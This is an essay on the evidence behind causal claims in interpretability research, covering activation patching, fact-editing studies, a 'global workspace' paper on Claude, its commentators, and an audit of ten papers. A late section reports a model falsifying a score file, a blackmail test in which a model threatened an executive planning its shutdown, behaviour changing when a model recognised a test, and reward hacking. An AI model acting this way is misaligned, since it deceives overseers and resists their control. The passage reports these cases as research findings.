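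The textbook also says that activation patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims" and move from speculation to "rigorous causal proof". This is right for the narrowest claim, that the patch caused whatever difference followed, because the experimenter changed one thing in a repeatable computation.

But van Duijn and colleagues go further and treat a recovery score near 1 as a sign that the component is a sufficient causal mediator of the information under study. In the four-unit network, take a = b = 1 as the clean run and a = b = 0 as the altered run. Copying h3 from the clean run into the altered one raises s to 2 and y to 1, so h3 gets a perfect score. Yet h3 carries only b, which never affects the output. The textbook warns that a probe may find information the model doesn't use, and patching needs a similar warning.

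### Where a model keeps its facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations at chosen layers and token positions to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring blocks of neurons had the largest effect in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers restored about ten neighbouring blocks at a time, so the method could identify a range of layers but not a single layer.

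"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposed that the model's middle blocks store facts about the subject of a prompt. It introduced an editing method, ROME, to test this and applied it to one such block. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference fact by fact. If restoring activations reveals where a fact is stored, an edit should work best in the layers where restoration has the largest effect for that fact. They found no such relationship for the ordinary task of replacing one fact with another. Edits could succeed in layers other than those with the largest restoration effects, and the choice of layer predicted success much better than the restoration results did. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact.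 For one of these, the restoration results were somewhat predictive of success, but the choice of layer was still far more predictive.

Both results can be true because the best place to change an answer need not be where the network keeps the information it normally uses, as the four-unit network shows. If the clean and altered runs differ only in a, restoring h1 or h2 brings the output back and restoring h3 or h4 does nothing, so the experiment correctly locates a in h1 and h2. But to make the network output 1 instead of 0 at a = 0, b = 1, an editor can change h4's outgoing weight from −2 to 0, which leaves the other three answers unchanged.

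Hase and colleagues showed that the success of the edits, one of the main reasons for believing the storage claim, doesn't support it. They did not find that the facts are stored somewhere else, and the restoration experiment's measurements still stand. Makelov and colleagues later suggested how an edit could succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, still uses a form of this idea in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He describes blocks of neurons as something like a database. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", he says, they retrieve basketball, Chicago and much else before it is clear which fact will be needed. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, because even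 if the model looks up facts at the name, edits elsewhere can also change the answer.

The textbook's account is less careful. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Meng and colleagues demonstrated that facts are often localised in particular middle-layer blocks, and that patching these "knowledge neurons" could force the model to produce a fact. But Meng and colleagues had restored the outputs of whole blocks, not individual neurons, so the textbook claims a more precise location than they had tested. It also omits the result from Hase and colleagues, published three years earlier, which had weakened the evidence for that location.

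### A workspace inside Claude

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness in the brain. It holds that many specialised processes work separately and outside awareness, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace from which all of them can read. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported something comparable in Claude. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from a method for finding words that a model is disposed to say:

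J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

Here h_l(t) is the residual stream at layer l and token t, and h_final(t′) is the stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much a small change in each number of h_l(t) changes each number of h_final(t′). The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the result by the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for possible tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. If an activation reads strongly along the "spider" direction, activations like it tend, across many contexts, to make the model say "spider" at some point.

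This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few J-lens directions, usually 25 at most. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that some link between the directions and the model's output is guaranteed, because they chose the directions for their effect on output. The more surprising result concerns words the model never outputs. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The researchers measured the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped them, leaving everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

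They then ran larger tests. In all but the last row of the table, success means the answer matching the swap became the model's first choice.

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | 54% (Haiku 4.5), 70% (Sonnet 4.5), 70% (Opus 4.5) |
| Only the part of that step's representation inside the J-space, 90 questions | 61% |
| Only the part outside the J-space, same questions | 28%, falling to 6% with the J-space part held fixed |
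| One country, month, animal or number, across 16 kinds of question | 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| The item the model had silently chosen from a category | 88% (new item among the top five outputs) |

The comparison between the inside and outside parts is the best evidence here. The outside part held 85% to 90% of the variation in the representation, yet swapping it had much less effect than swapping the inside part. Gurnee and colleagues also considered whether the "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping the spider and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the spider took effect about 17% earlier in the network.

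The swaps did not affect some tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model also broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and a swap raised the answer to 65. These two experiments used only eight and eleven passages, but the pattern was nearly the same on all of them.

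### The caveats and the retellings

The paper's title says without qualification that the representations it studies "form a global workspace", but the introduction is more cautious. Gurnee and colleagues claim several functional properties of a global workspace, but explicitly not the full architecture. They have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules. Their lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and they accept that it might miss workspace contents in the early layers. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

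The researchers predicted that automatic tasks would not need the J-space, but they also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing the J-space. Under that definition, the prediction can't fail. It is clear enough that continuing a passage is automatic, but the label is harder to apply in the broader tests, where the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions. This barely affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, but it reduced performance on a trivia test to below that of a smaller, intact model. Few people would have guessed beforehand that, of these two tasks, only the exam questions would count as automatic.

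Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, keeps most of the caveats about consciousness but leaves out how often the swaps worked. It reports that replacing France with China changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, and concludes that all four questions draw on one shared representation. Swaps of this kind worked in 76 of 192 trials. That is far more often than chance would predict, but it means the model only tends to use one representation for different questions, and the tendency is strongest for countries and weak for numbers.

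The summary also describes "deleting the J-space entirely", but the researchers removed only the ten strongest directions at each token across a band of layers, and they kept the directions for any word the model was about to say. They estimate that about 25 directions are typically active at once. According to the summary, Claude can recall simple facts without its J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the trivia result unless the trivia questions needed more than one step.

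Outside Anthropic, the wording varied. The personal blog MindBlog, in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), kept the important qualifications, reporting that the paper "argues" for something "functionally like" the brain's workspace. The law firm Paul, Weiss called a podcast episode *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* and described the workspace as "newly discovered", as if researchers had found an object inside the model rather than drawn a functional comparison. The only sign of doubt about the link to consciousness was the question mark in the title.

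### What the commentators accepted

Before publication, Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark, but raised three objections to an early draft. In brains, information enters the workspace abruptly (ignition), and the draft had not shown this. The J-space seemed to hold 25 items, while human working memory holds three or four. Brains also sustain the workspace through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass.

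Gurnee and colleagues added experiments in response. In one, they blended the input representations of two country names in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the network it jumped to one country or the other. Further analysis suggested that the active directions represent only about six distinct ideas in total. Dehaene and Naccache accept both results as relevant, but say it remains unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. The network's lack of loops remains a major difference.

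Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, focus on the lack of clear modules. In the traditional theory, the workspace broadcasts to all the modules. If a model has no clear modules, it isn't obvious what counts as broadcasting, even if many components read from the J-space. They consider the case for a global workspace "not conclusive", though they think the work should modestly raise estimates of the chance that language models are conscious.

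Nanda distinguishes four claims in the paper: models have a space for storing intermediate results, the J-lens helps to find it, the lens is useful in practice, and the space is analogous to a global workspace. He finds the evidence convincing for the first two and partly convincing for the third, and he declines to judge the fourth.

He also reports that his group replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The detailed results are more mixed, and Anthropic more accurately describes this work as replicating "some" of the findings. Tests involving several languages and misspelled words replicated, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the experimenters made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step,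 so the experiment couldn't rule out that "France" and "Paris" merely have similar directions.

There is good evidence that these Claude models use a small set of word-linked directions for some of their unspoken reasoning. It is less certain how widely this holds in other models. Calling this set a global workspace means deciding which parts of the brain theory matter, and the researchers who know that theory best don't agree that the set has all of those parts.

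### Why wording grows

The France example shows the effect of selection. Researchers use a successful case in the summary and the talk because it is easier to explain than a success rate. Likewise, anyone who sees only the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published would greatly overestimate how often the method succeeds.

Missing baselines can also make a limited result look like the discovery of a structure. Heap and colleagues got nearly the same interpretability score from a random network as from a trained one, so a high score alone is not good evidence of learned structure. Gurnee and colleagues did use baselines, comparing the J-space with both the rest of the representation and random directions.

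A subtler problem is that everyday verbs such as "plans" can have a testable meaning but also suggest more than the test showed. In one couplet, the J-lens showed "fight" as the coming rhyme before the model had written the line. Swapping it for "light" changed a word earlier in the line from "coming" to "morning", so the upcoming rhyme was affecting the choice of words before it. It is reasonable to call this planning, as long as the term isn't taken to mean that the model weighed several options.

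The word "intentions" has less support. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file instead of improving the system it was supposed to work on. The J-lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false numbers, and Anthropic writes that this reveals the model's intentions. But the J-lens might give the same reading if the model only recognised that the numbers were false, whatever had led it to type them.

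A third example from the same work is the blackmail test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Without intervention, the model never threatens him. When the researchers removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes did. Anthropic suggests that the good behaviour may have depended partly on the model recognising a test. Nanda expects a real effect but notes a more mundane explanation for part of it. Removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write those words, and what it writes affects what it does next.

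The effect of incentives is harder to document. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) observes that criticisms, failed replications and partial results rarely fit into a paper. They end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where later readers of the original may never see them. Companies also have an interest in striking findings about their own models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude without its weights. Anthropic reduced this problem by releasing code, supporting a public demonstration on open models and publishing its commentators' doubts. This evidence doesn't prove that incentives changed the wording of any particular paper.

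### An audit of ten papers

Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu attribute such overstated claims to the lack of a convention in interpretability for stating identifying assumptions, the conditions under which the data would single out a particular cause. Economists normally state these assumptions when they claim that one thing causes another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu looked for such statements in ten interpretability papers, including those by Wang, Bricken, Makelov, Canby and their colleagues.

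| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identifying assumptions in a section of their own? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could prove the causal claim wrong? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it use a validation score in place of stated assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Lin and Liu object that a validation score, such as faithfulness or interchange accuracy, shows what happened when the experimenter intervened but not why that result picks out the proposed mechanism. The perfect recovery score for h3 is an example. The two papers that separated these two questions, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were both mainly about how validation can fail.

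The audit is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves, and a single person coded them. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who saw only basic details such as titles and abstracts. They report that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, but nobody could have seen such a section from an abstract. On the question of disclosure, the coders agreed on 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

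kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It was 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements.

Some of Lin and Liu's coding is also questionable. They record no test in the indirect-object study that could have counted against its claim, but in that study Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads on which their circuit would do worst, and published the large gaps they found. Lin and Liu also fault the study for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. They say it patched 10 heads, although the circuit alone has 26.

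A paper can therefore test an assumption without listing it under a heading. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they can't estimate how common the problem is, and they base their argument on logic that doesn't depend on the counts. A causal claim always requires assumptions, and readers can judge the claim better if they know the assumptions.

### Four proposed remedies

Lin and Liu want authors to do five things:

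1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the method that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each one.
4. Test each important assumption, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

In the four-unit network, a researcher who reported h1 as the mechanism would have to write down the assumption that no unit outside the circuit can produce y = a. Writing it down suggests testing it by deleting h1, and the assumption fails because h2 takes over. The rule helps less with assumptions that nobody has thought of. Dormant directions surprised many people who used patching, and a numbered section of assumptions written in 2022 might not have included them.

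Lan and colleagues propose continuous review on a shared platform. Researchers could attach replications, failures and criticisms to a paper at any time, and the community would gradually turn its experience into guidelines. Early examples of these guidelines include testing on random samples as well as favourable ones, running every method on a random network, and trying several kinds of altered prompt when patching. The platform would also record which evidence each claim depends on. With such a record, a reader who looked up the 2022 claim about stored facts would have found the 2023 result attached to it.

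Their main example is the dispute over how small networks combine rearrangements. Both of the conflicting papers had passed peer review, so incompatible explanations can pass it. It is less clear that a platform would have settled the dispute sooner, since Wu and colleagues resolved it by working out new mathematics for how the neurons combine, which they published as an ordinary paper.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) argues for evaluating interpretability research by rerunning the experiments instead of relying on the written account. Rerunning can catch coding errors and results that depend on a lucky run, but not a misinterpretation, because patching h3 will give a perfect recovery score every time.

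The fourth remedy is statistical. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner to demonstrate a statistical error. Some spots in its brain appeared active because they had tested thousands without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of meaningless patterns. They want researchers to report uncertainty and test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

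The arithmetic is the same for networks. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the usual 5% threshold should expect about seven to pass even if none of them matters. One simple safeguard is to run the whole analysis on networks with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tried)

If none of 99 random networks matches the real one, p is 0.01. Other comparisons suit other claims. In the four-unit network, half of the hidden units reproduce y = a by themselves, so it is unremarkable that h1 does, even though it does so on every input. This kind of test can show that an explanation does no better than chance, but it can't be used to choose between two explanations that both do better, such as h1 and h2.

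### How much to ask for

Some researchers think such demands go too far. Lin and Liu answer three versions of this objection. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that authors can then avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. The second is that formal rules are premature, and they reply that experiments already depend on assumptions, whether or not anyone states them. The third is that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate, to which they reply that reviewers should learn to recognise it.

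The first reply leaves a large gap, because causal language in this field is mostly implicit. Lin and Liu found that eight of the ten abstracts they examined made causal claims only indirectly, through words such as "circuit". An author could delete the word "causal" and leave readers with the same impression. The worry about boilerplate is also serious, and Lan and colleagues share it. They want guidelines to set minimal requirements, and warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. They also think the field was right to be informal in its early years, when nobody knew what good practice looked like.

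Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges methods more by their practical usefulness than by how completely they explain a model. Nanda's view of the J-lens is typical. He expects it to miss important things, raise false alarms and be no help in some investigations, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique" would reliably flag everything important. He still wants to use it on Google's Gemini models, because it can suggest explanations of strange behaviour that an investigator hadn't considered. If the lens indicated that a model had recognised a test, he would consider that moderately more likely and look for other evidence.

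This standard is sensible for a tool that produces leads, but it is much lower than proof of a mechanism. Usefulness also has to be measured, and Nanda says he would love to see more data on how often the J-lens is wrong. Anthropic gave the lens to an automated auditing agent and compared it with other tools. By Nanda's account, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The answers treated as correct in that comparison came partly from another interpretability method, and Nanda isn't confident that they were correct.
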